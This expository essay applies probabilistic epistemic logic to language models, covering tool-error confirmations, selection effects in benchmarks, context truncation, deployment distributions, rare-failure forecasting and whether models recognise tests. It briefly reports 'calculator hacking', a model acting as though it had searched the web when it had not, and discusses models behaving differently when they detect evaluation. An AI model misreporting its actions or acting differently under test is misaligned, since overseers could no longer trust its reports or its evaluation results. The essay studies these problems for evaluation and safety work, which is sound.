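Whether the order has shipped is settled before the shop's model replies, so the theorem applies to the model's confirmations even when the sampler is random. It does not automatically apply to a claim about the rest of the model's reply, because the truth of that claim depends on tokens the sampler has not yet drawn.

Suppose the model has to copy the customer's order number into the tool call, and in 1% of conversations the sampler picks a wrong digit. The tool then looks up another order, whose status is independent of the customer's but has the same probabilities. Otherwise, the tool reports statuses accurately, as before, whether an order has shipped is random, and the model confirms shipment whenever it reads S.

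If the number in the tool call is right, the probability at S that the customer's order has shipped is 600/601. If it is wrong, S gives no information about that order, and the probability is 0.6. Overall, the share of true confirmations is 0.99 × 600/601 + 0.01 × 0.6, or about 99.4%. A shop that tested the assistant over many conversations would find this rate. But one confirmation in a hundred comes from a context that supports only 60% confidence, so the shop would be mistaken if it concluded that it can be 99.4% confident in any confirmation.

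Each such context contains evidence of the error, because the customer's number differs from the number in the tool call and both are present. When the model sends the confirmation anyway, it does what General A does in attacking after B's report. If software compares the two numbers and repeats the call until they match, every confirmation at S has a probability of 600/601. The network might also detect the mismatch itself, but the posterior assignment doesn't ensure that.

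The same problem affects any long task in which a model works from its own earlier output. At the start, a success rate averages over the errors the sampler might make. Once the sampler has picked tokens, they become part of the model's local state, and the posterior probability of success depends on them. A developer who reports that an agent completes 95% of its tasks has given a prior probability, which is the right number for deciding whether to start a task. The decision to let the agent take an irreversible step halfway through depends on the probability of success given the context so far, which may be far lower.

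### The customer who already knows

So far the opponent has known no more than the model. We can now treat the customer as a second agent in the run space, who has phoned the warehouse and knows whether the order has shipped. The model has read S but does not know what the warehouse said.

At the 600 points where the order has shipped, the joint probability of shipment is 1. At the remaining point, the error run, the customer knows that the order has not shipped. Only this point is compatible with both the model's context and the customer's knowledge, so the joint probability there is 0. The model cannot exclude this point, so it knows to degree 0 that the order has shipped. With the same tool and model, the degree was 600/601 against a customer with no inside information.

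Suppose that after each confirmation the shop sells a one-dollar guarantee that pays the customer 601 dollars if the confirmation is false. If customers buy it without knowing anything more, the shop collects 601 dollars in fees for every 601 confirmations, pays out once, and breaks even. If they buy it only when they know that the order has not shipped, the shop pays 601 dollars for every dollar it collects, and it would lose money at any fee smaller than the compensation.

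This matters even if the customer places no bet, because the customer can choose when to ask. Suppose the 1,000 runs describe all of the shop's orders, and customers ask only when they know that their order has not shipped. Then there are 400 conversations. In 399 of them, the tool returns N and the model correctly says that the order has not shipped. In the other one, the tool returns S and the model wrongly confirms that the order has shipped. Every confirmation the model sends is therefore false, although it still makes only one mistake per 1,000 orders.

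Real customers probably select less strictly. The Dundee game shows how to handle milder selection when its rule is known. One player tosses two fair coins and, unless both land tails, invites the other to guess the first coin. In 10,000 games, about 7,500 lead to an invitation, and the first coin is heads in about 5,000 of those. The invitation is therefore evidence that raises the probability of heads from 1/2 to 2/3.

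If the shop knows that people are ten times as likely to ask when their order has not shipped, the probability of shipment at S is 600/(600 + 10), or about 0.984. If they are 600 times as likely, the probability is 1/2. A shop can estimate this factor from its records and treat the customers' selection as chance. If its shipping figures come only from orders that customers asked about, they already include this effect and need no correction.

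A Bayesian might object that the joint figure is not a probability, because an agent's probability for a fact should depend on the agent's evidence and not on who else knows the answer. An offer from a well-informed person is further evidence, and the agent should update on it, as the player in the Dundee game does. The degree of 0 would then describe only how an agent should bet if it has no idea how the opponent chooses.

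That description seems fair, and the betting theorem does not conflict with it. The theorem ensures safety against every rule the opponent might follow, including the worst. That standard is too strict if the shop has reasonable evidence about why people ask, for the same reason that a minimum over all possible forgers was too strict for an ordinary order. But if customers can profit from a false confirmation and know when one is likely, past behaviour is a weak basis for an estimate, because the offer of compensation may change who asks. In that case, it makes sense to use the joint assignment or not to offer the guarantee.

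### Questions chosen because models failed

Some tests of language models select their questions in a similar way. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) collected difficult questions from experts in many subjects. Software first put each question to several leading models, and a question with an exact answer went on to human reviewers only if every model got it wrong. The experts made more than 70,000 attempts, about 13,000 of which passed this filter, and the finished exam has 2,500 questions.

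Phan and colleagues also asked each model to state its confidence in its answers, and measured calibration, which here means how well stated confidence matches the share of correct answers. GPT-4o, one of the models used in the filter, answered only about 3% of the questions correctly and had a calibration error of about 90%. In other words, it was nearly always wrong and nearly always very confident. (Models released since then answer many more of the questions correctly.)

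Selection alone can produce figures like these. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model answers 1,000 questions with 90% confidence and gets 900 right. An examiner who knows the answers keeps only the 100 it got wrong. If the model repeats its answers with the same confidence, it scores 0%, and its calibration error is 90 percentage points. The customer who asks only about unshipped orders creates the same kind of mismatch between confidence and accuracy. A high calibration error on this exam is therefore weak evidence that a model would be overconfident on unfiltered questions.

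The analogy is imperfect. An opponent who knows the outcome of the current bet can make sure that the agent always loses, but the exam's filter used the models' earlier answers, and a model that samples its reply may answer differently the next time. Phan and colleagues give this as a reason why the filtered models scored above zero. The filter also didn't use answers from some models, such as DeepSeek-R1, which still answered only about 9% of the questions correctly, with a calibration error above 70%. This may be because different models fail on the same questions, so that selecting against some also selects against others, or because the questions are very hard.

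The text of a question also gives the model information that S did not give it about the customer. A highly specialised question whose answer is hard to look up looks like an exam question, and a careful model could lower its confidence for that reason. If the model would usually get such questions wrong even without a filter, its posterior probability of being right is low, and stating 90% is a mistake even after allowing for selection. The exam's published figures do not separate this mistake from the effect of the filter. One could estimate the filter's effect by also measuring calibration on the questions that failed it, although their writers were already trying to find questions that models would get wrong.

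## The moment of assessment: the third adversary

The probabilities so far depend on the system being synchronous. A system is synchronous for an agent if the agent can have the same local state at (r, m) and (r′, m′) only when m = m′. The points the agent considers possible then all have the same time, and each run contains at most one of them, so an analyst can give each point the weight of its run. In an asynchronous system, the agent may have the same local state at different times, even within one run, so the probabilities of runs no longer determine the probabilities of points. *Undecidable Cases of Model Checking Probabilistic Temporal-Epistemic Logic*, for example, covers only synchronous systems because probabilistic knowledge is harder to define in asynchronous ones.

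### Ten tosses without a clock

In an example from Halpern and Tuttle, someone tosses a fair coin ten times. An agent with no clock sees none of the results. It knows that at least one toss has taken place, but not how many. What probability should it give to the claim that the latest toss landed heads?

There are 1,024 equally likely runs, and the agent considers ten points possible in each, one after every toss. The computation tree assigns each run a probability of 1/1024 but does not divide it among the run's ten points. A set of these points therefore has a definite probability only if it contains, for each run, all ten points or none. "The latest toss landed heads" is true at some points of a run and false at others, unless all ten tosses came out the same. The set of points where it is true is therefore non-measurable, meaning that it has no definite probability.

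The probability that the latest toss landed heads can still be bounded. The lower bound is 1/1024, because the claim holds at all ten points only in the run with ten heads. The upper bound is 1023/1024, because the claim holds at at least one point in every run except the one with ten tails. Under the posterior assignment, the agent therefore knows to degree 1/1024 that the latest toss landed heads.

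This seems very low for a fair coin. If we fix the moment, say just after the seventh toss, the latest toss is heads in 512 of the 1,024 runs, so the probability is 1/2. The probability is the same if we fix the moment after any other toss, or if somebody picks the moment at random without regard to the results. The bounds are wide because the moment might depend on how the coin landed.

### Choosing a point from each run

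Halpern and Tuttle define a cut as a set containing exactly one point from each run the agent considers possible. Each point in a cut can take the probability of its run, so a fact has a definite probability once the cut is fixed. The third adversary chooses the cut.

One cut consists of the point after the seventh toss in every run, and the probability that the latest toss is heads is then 1/2. Another consists of the first point in each run at which the latest toss is tails, or the final point if the run has no tails. In that cut, the latest toss is heads only in the run with ten heads, so the probability is 1/1024.

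Halpern and Tuttle prove that the lower bound under the posterior assignment equals the lowest probability over all cuts. To make a fact as improbable as possible, the adversary picks a point in each run where the fact is false, if the run has one. The fact is then true at the chosen point only in runs where it holds at every point the agent considers possible, and the total probability of those runs is the lower bound. The same argument with true and false exchanged gives the upper bound.

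Michael Fischer and Lenore Zuck had earlier built cuts from global states instead of individual points. Runs that have not yet diverged share a global state, so the adversary must treat them alike. It can therefore react to what has happened but cannot look ahead, whereas Halpern and Tuttle's cuts allow it to do both.

An adversary can lower the probability that the latest toss landed heads to 1/1024 without looking ahead, because it only has to wait for tails. To do the same for the *next* toss, it has to look ahead. Suppose the agent cannot tell apart the ten moments that come just before a toss. An adversary who knows the whole run can pick a moment just before tails in every run but one, so the probability that the next toss lands heads falls to 1/1024. Under Fischer and Zuck's rule it stays at 1/2, since no pattern of past tosses affects the next one. Their rule seems better for a person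 watching events unfold. The unrestricted cuts better describe someone who searches a finished record for a suitable moment, because that person knows how each run continued.

### Sleeping Beauty

Every run in the coin example passes through the agent's local state ten times. In the Sleeping Beauty problem, which the philosopher Adam Elga discussed in 2000, the number differs between runs. Researchers put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her on Monday only. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday, give her a drug that makes her forget that waking, and wake her again on Tuesday. When she wakes, how confident should she be that the coin landed heads?

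Halpern (2004), in *Sleeping Beauty Reconsidered*, models this with two runs and three points at which Beauty has just woken. He compares two ways of weighting them:

| Point | Halpern and Tuttle | Elga |
|---|---|---|
| heads, Monday | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| tails, Monday | 1/2 shared with Tuesday | 1/3 |
| tails, Tuesday | 1/2 shared with Monday | 1/3 |

Halpern and Tuttle's method keeps the probability of each run and leaves open how to divide it among the run's points. Elga's gives every point the full probability of its run and then scales the results so that they add up to 1. Let n(r) be the number of points in run r at which the agent has its present local state. The total weight of run r is then

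> P(r) / Σ P(r′) for Halpern and Tuttle, and n(r)P(r) / Σ n(r′)P(r′) for Elga,

where the sums cover all runs that pass through that local state. The two agree if n(r) is the same for every such run with positive probability. They agree in the coin example, where treating the ten moments as equally likely makes the probability of heads 1/2. For Beauty they disagree, and the third adversary cannot be the reason. How the coin landed does not change during a run, so heads has probability 1/2 in every cut.

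Elga argues for 1/3 by first supposing that Beauty learns it is Monday. She should then consider heads and tails equally likely, so the two Monday points should have equal weight. If the coin landed tails, she has no reason to favour Monday over Tuesday, so the two tails points should also have equal weight. All three points therefore get 1/3.

Halpern objects that the probability of heads *given* that it is Monday may differ from its probability once Beauty *learns* that it is Monday. He adds runs in which she learns the day, and in those runs heads has probability 1/2 on Monday, even with Halpern and Tuttle's weighting. In the runs where she does not learn it, the probability of heads given that it is Monday is (1/2) / (1/2 + 1/4) = 2/3, if Monday and Tuesday are equally likely after tails. So one can accept Elga's starting point and still answer 1/2, though Halpern grants that this does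 not show 1/3 to be wrong.

One argument for 1/2 is that Beauty knew on Sunday that she would wake, so she learns nothing about the coin by waking. With Elga's weighting, her probability for heads still drops from 1/2 to 1/3. This conflicts with Bas van Fraassen's Reflection Principle, which in its general form requires a person's present probability to lie within the range of those they might have later. Halpern proves that his and Tuttle's weighting satisfies a version of the principle whenever the agent has perfect recall, meaning that its local state determines the sequence of local states it has been through. He also gives an extreme case in which heads has probability 0.99 and tails leads to 9,900 wakings. With Elga's weighting, Beauty goes to sleep 99% confident of heads and wakes up 99% confident of tails.

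Milano defends 1/3 in *Bayesian Beauty*, arguing that it satisfies the standard principles of rationality once we represent the problem correctly. Christopher Hitchcock also supports 1/3, using bets that look fair to someone who answers 1/2 but together guarantee a $5 loss. Before the experiment, Beauty pays $15 for a bet that returns $30 on tails. At each waking, she pays $10 for one that returns $20 on heads. If the coin lands heads, she loses $15 and gains $10. If it lands tails, she gains $15 and loses $10 twice. Halpern constructs a similar series that guarantees a $5 loss for someone who answers 1/3, by settling the bets made on waking only once per experiment.

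These bets suggest that the two answers measure different things. If Beauty earns a dollar for each correct answer, always saying "tails" earns her a dollar on average and always saying "heads" earns 50 cents. If she can earn only one dollar per experiment, both strategies do equally well. Heads occurs in half of the experiments and at a third of the wakings, so an analyst has to decide whether to count experiments or wakings before choosing a weighting.

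Halpern attributes the difficulty to the lack of a clock rather than to the drug. The same two runs can describe someone who forgets nothing but does not notice time passing, and the same question arises about her probability of heads.

### When a language model loses the clock

The same definitions apply to a language model. If the model's local state is its full context and every new token counts as one tick, the system is synchronous, because the length of the context gives the time. If the clock counts seconds, the system is asynchronous, because the context stays the same while the customer is away. An order that had not shipped when the tool returned N may ship during that time.

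Software does not always keep the full context. According to Anthropic's developer guide *Context windows*, its programming interface keeps earlier messages in full by default, though with some older models it removes their past reasoning. Chat interfaces can instead drop the oldest text as new text arrives. For long conversations, Anthropic recommends compaction, which replaces earlier parts with a summary. OpenAI's *Compaction* describes a similar service that takes a full context and returns a shorter one. OpenAI also has an optional setting that drops items from the middle of an overlong conversation, according to the documentation for Pydantic's library for calling such models. Without it, the request fails. Developers can also remove old tool results, according to Anthropic's *Context editing*. In the shop, that could delete the S or N itself.

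If a sliding window keeps only the last L tokens, the context no longer determines the time once a token has been dropped. Let w be any text of L tokens. If one run begins with w and another begins with one extra token followed by w, the model has the same context at time L in the first run and at time L + 1 in the second. The run space contains both runs if it allows any text. A summary has the same effect if the same summary can occur at different stages of a conversation.

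A timestamp or message counter that remains after the software removes text would again let the model tell how far into the conversation it is. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 receive a running count of the tokens they have used and have left. This count shows how full the context window is, which reveals the position in the conversation only if the software has not removed anything.

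Suppose a model makes 100 tool calls during a long task, each with an independent 1/400 chance of error, and after every call the software reduces the context to the same short summary. At any fixed moment, the latest call was correct with probability 0.9975, which is the right figure for an inspector who looks in at random times. But if a supervisor interrupts the model when a call goes wrong, the moment of assessment depends on the error. The guaranteed probability that the latest call was correct is then only (399/400)¹⁰⁰, or about 0.78, the probability that all 100 calls are correct.

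The model's local state can also recur more often in some runs than in others, as with Beauty. Suppose that of 1,000 customers, 600 have orders that have shipped, and each asks about their order once. The other 400 ask once a day for three days, and their orders remain unshipped throughout. Every chat starts with the same words, and the model has no memory of earlier chats. Before the model calls the tool, the probability that the order has shipped is 0.6 if we count orders. If we count chats, 600 of the 1,800 concern shipped orders, so the probability is 1/3. A shop that wants to know how often a reply of "shipped" would be true should count chats.

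If the model had a record of how many times the customer had asked, it would not need either figure for a repeated question. From the second chat onwards, it could determine from that record, before calling the tool, that the order had not shipped.

### Which token to assess

Even a model that keeps its full context has different information at different tokens. Suppose the shop's model writes "Your order has probably shipped, let me check", then calls the tool and reads N, which means that the order has not shipped. The model did not have that information when it wrote the claim. Anyone who compares a claim with the information the model had must therefore specify the token at which it had it. The token where the claim begins is usually a better choice than the end of the conversation, because information that arrived later could not have affected the claim.

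The same choice arises for a detector, a small program that takes a model's activations at a token and returns a score, such as how likely a statement is to be false. The model computes activations at every token, so the detector can be applied at many points in each reply. Halpern and Tuttle's theory does not cover detectors, but we can extend it by treating the detector as the agent. Its local state is then the activations it reads at one token, which may or may not reveal the token's position.

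Some detectors read only the last token of each reply, so the point of assessment doesn't depend on the scores. However, the last token may be far from the claim being assessed, for example if the model writes that an order has shipped and then adds two paragraphs about the returns policy.

A detector that uses the highest-scoring token chooses its moment of assessment after seeing the whole reply, as a third adversary with hindsight would. Suppose it wrongly flags any given token of a true reply with probability 1%. If it scores only the last token, it raises a false alarm on 1% of true replies. If it takes the highest score among 50 tokens and the errors are independent, the rate rises to 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%. Neighbouring tokens tend to have similar scores, so the real increase is probably smaller. A developer can correct for it by using the highest score from each reply in a set known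 to be true, instead of single-token scores, to set the alarm threshold.

Averaging the scores over a reply uses every point, so it does not correspond to a cut. It is closer to dividing a run's probability equally among its points, because each reply has the same total weight whatever its length. If a tester instead pools the tokens of all replies, long replies count for more, as in Elga's weighting. For example, a test set might contain 90 true replies of 10 tokens each and 10 false ones of 100 tokens each. A detector that flagged every token as false would then have an accuracy of 10% when scored by reply and about 53% when scored by token.

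## Deployment distributions

The shop's degrees of knowledge depend on the proportions in a table of 1,000 runs, which we assumed. For a real assistant, an analyst would try to estimate those proportions from records of its use. A deployment distribution is a probability distribution over the inputs a model receives in actual use during a stated period. Two analysts with the same records can still arrive at different distributions, because this definition leaves several choices to the analyst.

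### Stating the distribution

To specify a deployment distribution, an analyst has to name the product, the users and the period. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) does this in unusual detail. It covers ChatGPT conversations with OpenAI's GPT-5 series between August 2025 and March 2026, and only from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. It excludes temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and traffic from OpenAI employees, enterprise customers, the coding product Codex and outside programs that call the models. The reported error rates apply only to the remaining conversations, and a law firm with an enterprise account could see quite different ones.

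The sampling unit can be a token, a message or a conversation. Williams and colleagues sample user messages uniformly, so a conversation with 50 user messages counts 50 times as much as a conversation with one. Similarly, long replies count for more when a tester pools tokens.

The analyst also has to say whether the distribution covers only what users write, or tool results and the state of the world as well. We need the joint probabilities of the order's status, the customer's message and the tool result to find the degree to which the model knows at S that the order has shipped. A chat log contains the message and the result but not the status, so the error run looks the same as the 600 good runs. The shop can find it only by checking the conversations against the warehouse's records.

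### Support and weights

If R consists of the runs with positive probability, the support determines what the model knows, and the runs' probabilities affect only the degrees. If the shop's tool wrongly returned S for 100 orders in 1,000 instead of 1, the model would know the same facts at S, but the degree for "shipped" would fall from 600/601 to 600/700, or about 0.86.

A log covers only part of the support, so a run that nobody has recorded may still be possible. No number of correct results at S can therefore show that the model knows, although one confirmed error shows that it does not.

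Degrees are also hard to estimate from logs, because the theory defines them separately for each local state. In the shop example, every customer produces the same context. In real use, most long contexts probably occur only once, and the frequency of a fact in a single conversation is either 0 or 1. The analyst therefore has to group similar contexts, such as all those in which the tool returned S, and average over the group. That average can hide contexts that support much less confidence, as it did when some tool calls contained the wrong order number.

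### No failures in n conversations

Suppose a fraction p of conversations fail and the shop checks n independent ones. The probability that it finds no failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this probability falls to 0.05:

> (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The 3 is approximately the natural logarithm of 20. With 3,000 clean conversations, the bound is about 0.001, which is the rate of the tool error in the table. If the error occurs at that rate, the shop has a 5% chance of missing it in 3,000 conversations and a 37% chance in 1,000.

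The 95% confidence level means that the method gives a bound below the true failure rate in at most 5% of samples. It is not the probability that p is below 0.001, because computing that would require a prior over failure rates.

Only conversations in which the tool returned S count toward the degree at S, and there would be about 1,803 of these in 3,000. If the order had shipped in all of them, the upper bound on the error rate at S would be about 3/1,803, or 1/601. So even a log with no errors supports a degree of only about 600/601, which is the same as the degree if the error run exists.

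The bound requires independent conversations, but tool failures often come in clusters. If faults last a whole day and the 3,000 conversations come from 30 days, the effective sample size is closer to 30, which gives a bound of about 10%. The bound also requires the shop to recognise every failure. If its checks miss half of them, a sample with no detected failures is consistent with a failure rate of up to about 6/n.

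Williams and colleagues had to allow for imperfect checks when they searched for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody had listed in advance. They assumed that there were at most ten new kinds and that their automated audit would detect any that occurred at least ten times. With about 700,000 sampled replies, the audit would then have a 95% chance of detecting every new kind with a rate of at least 0.00286%, or 20 expected cases. The simple bound of 3/n would be about 0.0004%. They found no new kind in GPT-5.4's conversations. They acknowledge that the evidence that the audit is sensitive enough is thin. It comes from one fairly common behaviour, calculator hacking, in which GPT-5.1 used its browser tool as a calculator while acting as though it had searched the web.

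### Drift and feedback

A bound on the failure rate calculated from one month's log may not hold the next month. If 1% of the new conversations are of a kind missing from the log, the bound doesn't cover them, and all of them could fail. Even if at most 0.1% of the other conversations fail, the overall failure rate could then be about 1.1%. Williams and colleagues found that misbehaviour rates typically changed more while a single model was in use than from one model to the next. Updates to the models' standing instructions may explain part of this.

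A model's replies also affect which inputs it receives later. Suppose the shop's model starts telling customers with unshipped orders to ask again the next day, and each does so once. The same 1,000 orders now produce 600 chats about shipped orders and 800 about unshipped ones. The share of chats about shipped orders falls from 60% to about 43%, although the warehouse works as before.

A customer's second message responds to the model's first reply, so a distribution over whole conversations describes a particular model together with its users. To predict how a new model will do, the analyst needs a probability for each possible next user message, given the conversation so far. Together with the model's sampling rule and the probabilities for its tools, these probabilities give a computation tree. A log from an old model covers only the parts of this tree that the old model reached.

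### Replaying real conversations

Williams and colleagues avoid most of this problem by predicting one reply at a time. They take a real conversation up to some user message, discard what followed, and have the new model write the next reply. The earlier replies still come from the old model. In their preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the estimates.

They used replay to forecast how often GPT-5.4 would show 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and fixed the forecasts before looking at the results. They also applied it retrospectively to earlier models. OpenAI's usual tests, which consist of prompts that had caused trouble before, covered nine of the 20 kinds. In 13 cases, the rate of one of these nine changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. Replay correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of these cases, and the usual tests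 in seven.

Replay was less successful at predicting GPT-5.4's actual rates. On average, it did no better than assuming that every rate would match the previous model's. The largest error was for calculator hacking, where the forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and the observed rate was 35.2.

To find the source of such errors, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 continue both its own conversations and those of the earlier GPT-5.2. They concluded that the change in conversations alone would have thrown estimates off by at most a factor of about 2.5. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the replay software and the real product. Drift and feedback may matter more when a new model's abilities change what people ask it to do.

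Tools are harder to replay than messages because their results depend on the outside world. For coding tasks inside OpenAI, Williams and colleagues used another language model to imitate the tools. When this model had access to the original conversation, the code, past tool results and read-only services, a judge model mistook the simulated sessions for real ones 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Without that access, the figure was 11.6%.

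A tool result can be convincing but false, and false results can occur at the wrong rate. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes simulated customer conversations at the company Nubank, in which any tool that stores or changes data returns an invented response in the right format. The simulation therefore doesn't test how the real systems behind those tools behave. If the shop replaced its order tool in the same way, the simulation would contain no error runs unless somebody wrote one in.

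Outsiders rarely have access to a company's logs. Williams and colleagues repeated their forecasts with WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. Old public conversations are therefore a usable substitute for recent private logs of ordinary chat, at least with OpenAI's models.

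### Distributions written as programs

An analyst without a log can write down a distribution instead. *Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) presents a programming language for this purpose. A program draws a random part of a graph and turns it into a prompt. In one example, each node is a question that invites a harmful answer, and edges connect questions with similar meanings. A random path through the graph then gives the user's turns in a conversation on related topics.

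The program draws each prompt independently, so standard statistics apply. Chaudhary and colleagues use the Clopper–Pearson interval, an exact confidence interval for an unknown probability. With no failures in n trials, the usual two-sided 95% interval has an upper limit of about 3.7/n. This is slightly above the one-sided limit of about 3/n because the two-sided interval divides the 5% error probability between its two ends.

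In simulated driving scenes with right turns in the rain, the model Qwen-VL gave a safe answer at most 10% of the time. In the same study, BEAVER bounded the probability of a leak for each of a sample of prompts designed to extract private email addresses. Qwen-3 (4B) had at least a 24% chance of revealing an address.

These figures hold only for the distributions in the programs. They do not measure how often a driver would get unsafe advice, because real roads may not contain these scenes in the same proportions. But a reader can inspect the programs and dispute the choices made in them, which is difficult with a private log.

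Averaging over prompts can also hide a few on which a model does very badly. Spieker and colleagues instead count how many inputs meet a standard. For each of N inputs, they compute a lower bound Pᵢ on the probability that the model's output has some property. The coverage at a threshold θ is the share of inputs that reach it:

> coverage(θ) = (number of inputs with Pᵢ ≥ θ) / N.

Plotting this share for every θ from 0 to 1 gives a coverage curve. Because the Pᵢ are lower bounds, the curve lies at or below the true share at every θ.

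For the model that plans machining operations, the property was that each plan puts shaping operations first and finishing operations last. At θ = 0.9, coverage was 57.6% for the version trained on 15% of the data, 97.1% for the 30% version and 100% for the 50% version. The lower figures are due to discarded paths, which were not known to violate the rule. Coverage for the 30% version stayed at 97% or higher up to temperature 1 but fell sharply at 1.3.

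Each part counts once in these figures, however often a factory needs it. If 97.1% of the 4,312 test parts meet the threshold, about 125 miss it. If those 125 parts made up half of a factory's orders, only about half of the orders would meet the threshold. Spieker and colleagues note that test inputs must represent actual use for the measured coverage to apply to that use. They report no coverage for their model of chemical formulas because its 200 prompts were not a random sample from any real use.

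### Forecasting failures too rare to sample

A service that handles billions of messages will receive inputs that no test set contains. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict the worst of them from a smaller sample. They start from the probability p(x) that a query x produces a given behaviour. This probability can be positive even if every reply seen so far was harmless, so it contains more information than a record of passes and failures.

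Let Q(n) be the value of p(x) that only one query in n reaches. Jones and colleagues assume that, for large n, −log Q(n) follows a power law in n, shrinking by the same factor each time n grows tenfold. They estimate this factor from the ten queries in the sample with the highest p(x), then extrapolate to larger n.

For example, suppose one query in 100 has a probability of at least 10⁻⁶ of producing a harmful reply, and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻⁴. The size of the exponent has fallen by a third, from 6 to 4. If it falls by another third with each further tenfold step, one query in 10,000 will have a probability of at least 10^(−2.67), or about 0.002, and one in 100,000 will have at least 0.017. A sample of 1,000 queries could easily produce no harmful replies and still support this forecast.

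Jones and colleagues tested the method on model-written queries asking how to make dangerous substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest p(x) among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error, measured in powers of ten, corresponds to a factor of about 50, so some misses were very large. In most of these tests, p(x) was the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which takes little compute to calculate but leaves out other ways of giving the same instructions.

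*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) sets out two assumptions that the forecast depends on. The pattern in the sample must continue to much rarer queries, and the sample must include the kinds of query that will be most dangerous in use. Suppose one dangerous kind makes up one query in 20,000. A sample of 1,000 queries has a 5% chance of containing it, and if it doesn't, the forecast won't account for that kind. A sample of 90,000 has a 99% chance. In the paper's test with natural prompts, scores in deployment were higher than the fitted line predicted.

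In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) estimate p(x) for any harmful reply instead of one specific sentence. They alter the model's activations to make harmful replies more common, sample from the altered model, and weight each reply by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. If the altered model gives a harmful reply 10% of the time and each such reply is 1,000 times less likely under the original, the estimate is 0.1/1,000, or 10⁻⁴. This method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than drawing replies from the original model.

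Angell and colleagues also found that harmless-looking changes in wording can greatly change the probability of a harmful reply. For a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, one paraphrase raised the estimated probability that the model Phi-4 would reply harmfully from about one in a million to 0.19. An analyst who records only the topics people ask about could therefore misjudge this probability by several orders of magnitude. Their forecasts used paraphrases of questions from a safety test, and they leave a realistic distribution of ordinary prompts to future work.

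Estimating how often a rare behaviour occurs and finding typical examples of it are separate problems. *PosteriorBench* (Xun, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) tested methods for finding such examples on a small model, for behaviours with probabilities between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻¹. It compared the results with the real cases among a billion sampled replies. No method represented the real cases faithfully while using little compute. A search can therefore show that a run is possible but misrepresent how the failure usually looks.

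### Does the model know it is being tested?

Developers worry that a model might behave well only when it recognises a test. Suppose some cue, such as an exam-style question, appears in 90% of tests and 1% of real conversations. If R contains real conversations with the same context as a test, the model does not know that it is being tested. The probability that it is being tested, given the cue, depends on how common tests are:

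| Mix of conversations | Probability of a test, given the cue |
|---|---|
| equal numbers | 0.9/(0.9 + 0.01), or about 0.99 |
| one test per 10,000 real conversations | 0.9/(0.9 + 100), or about 0.009 |

In both rows, the cue is 90 times as likely to appear in a test as in a real conversation. If one in 10,000 conversations is a test, a conversation containing the cue is more likely than not to be a test only if the cue appears in fewer than 0.009% of real conversations.

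The mix also depends on the period. Before its release, a model may receive only tests. If its context shows a date before the release, and every run in R with that date is a test, the model can identify the run as a test from the date alone.

Recent experiments mixed tests and real conversations in much more equal numbers. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 413 transcripts of tests and 333 of real use, and asked whether each came from a test. They report the probability that a randomly chosen test gets a higher score than a randomly chosen real conversation, counting ties as half. This probability ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where guessing gives 0.5. It does not depend on the proportion of tests, so it measures how well a model separates the two groups, but not how likely a conversation with a high score is to be a test.

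The scores depended on which real conversations were used. In a separate comparison, which model wrote the replies explained about 11% of the variation, and every judge rated Claude Opus 4.5's conversations as the most like real use. Li and colleagues warn that their public transcripts probably do not match any company's traffic.

Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify its own conversations in a fresh context. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts from each group of traditional tests as tests, along with 5.38% of real conversations. If tests and real conversations were equally common, a conversation labelled as a test would have about a 0.95 probability of being one. If there were one test per 10,000 real conversations, there would be about 538 false alarms for each correct label, and the probability would be about 0.002. Some of the false alarms came from users informally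 trying out the model, so this probability also depends on what counts as a test.

A model's written reasoning can provide a rarer but stronger cue. GPT-5.2's reasoning explicitly described the conversation as an alignment test in up to 26.8% of transcripts from one group of tests, but in only 0.018% of real conversations. If one conversation in 10,000 were a test, such a remark would raise the probability of a test to only about 0.13.

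Researchers can also look in a model's activations for signs that it recognizes a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) used 200 prompts from WildChat and 200 from tests, and found that a simple linear rule could separate them. Even a rule that made no mistakes on 200 independent real prompts could, by the 3/n bound, have a false-alarm rate as high as 1.5%. If one prompt in 10,000 were a test, that rate would produce about 150 false alarms for every test. The rule might also rely on differences between WildChat and the chosen tests that are unrelated to testing.

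None of these measurements shows what a model would do with the cue. Li and colleagues asked each model directly, which may prompt a distinction that the model would not otherwise make. A model's behaviour may also reflect the mix of conversations in its training data rather than the mix in deployment. The model may therefore still respond to the cue even if the probability of a test in real use is low.

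Replay weakens the cue that a model could use to recognise a test. If a developer replays a real conversation exactly, the model has the same context as in the original, so by the clause for K it cannot know that it is in a test. In Williams and colleagues' experiment, the rates at which GPT-5.2 recognised or mentioned a test in replayed conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real use. The remaining differences could come from the replay software, or from the removal of personal details if this leaves traces that a real user's messages would not contain.

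## All token sequences

An analyst who cannot estimate what users will write can instead admit every sequence of tokens that fits in the model's context window. If the vocabulary has v tokens and the window holds n of them, there are v + v² + … + vⁿ such sequences. GPT-2, a model that OpenAI released in 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and a window of 1,024, so

> 50,257 + 50,257² + … + 50,257^1,024 ≈ 10^4,814.

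A computer that had tested a trillion sequences a second since the Big Bang would have tested about 4 × 10²⁹ by now. Nearly all sequences are gibberish, and only about one in 50,257 is shorter than the full context window.

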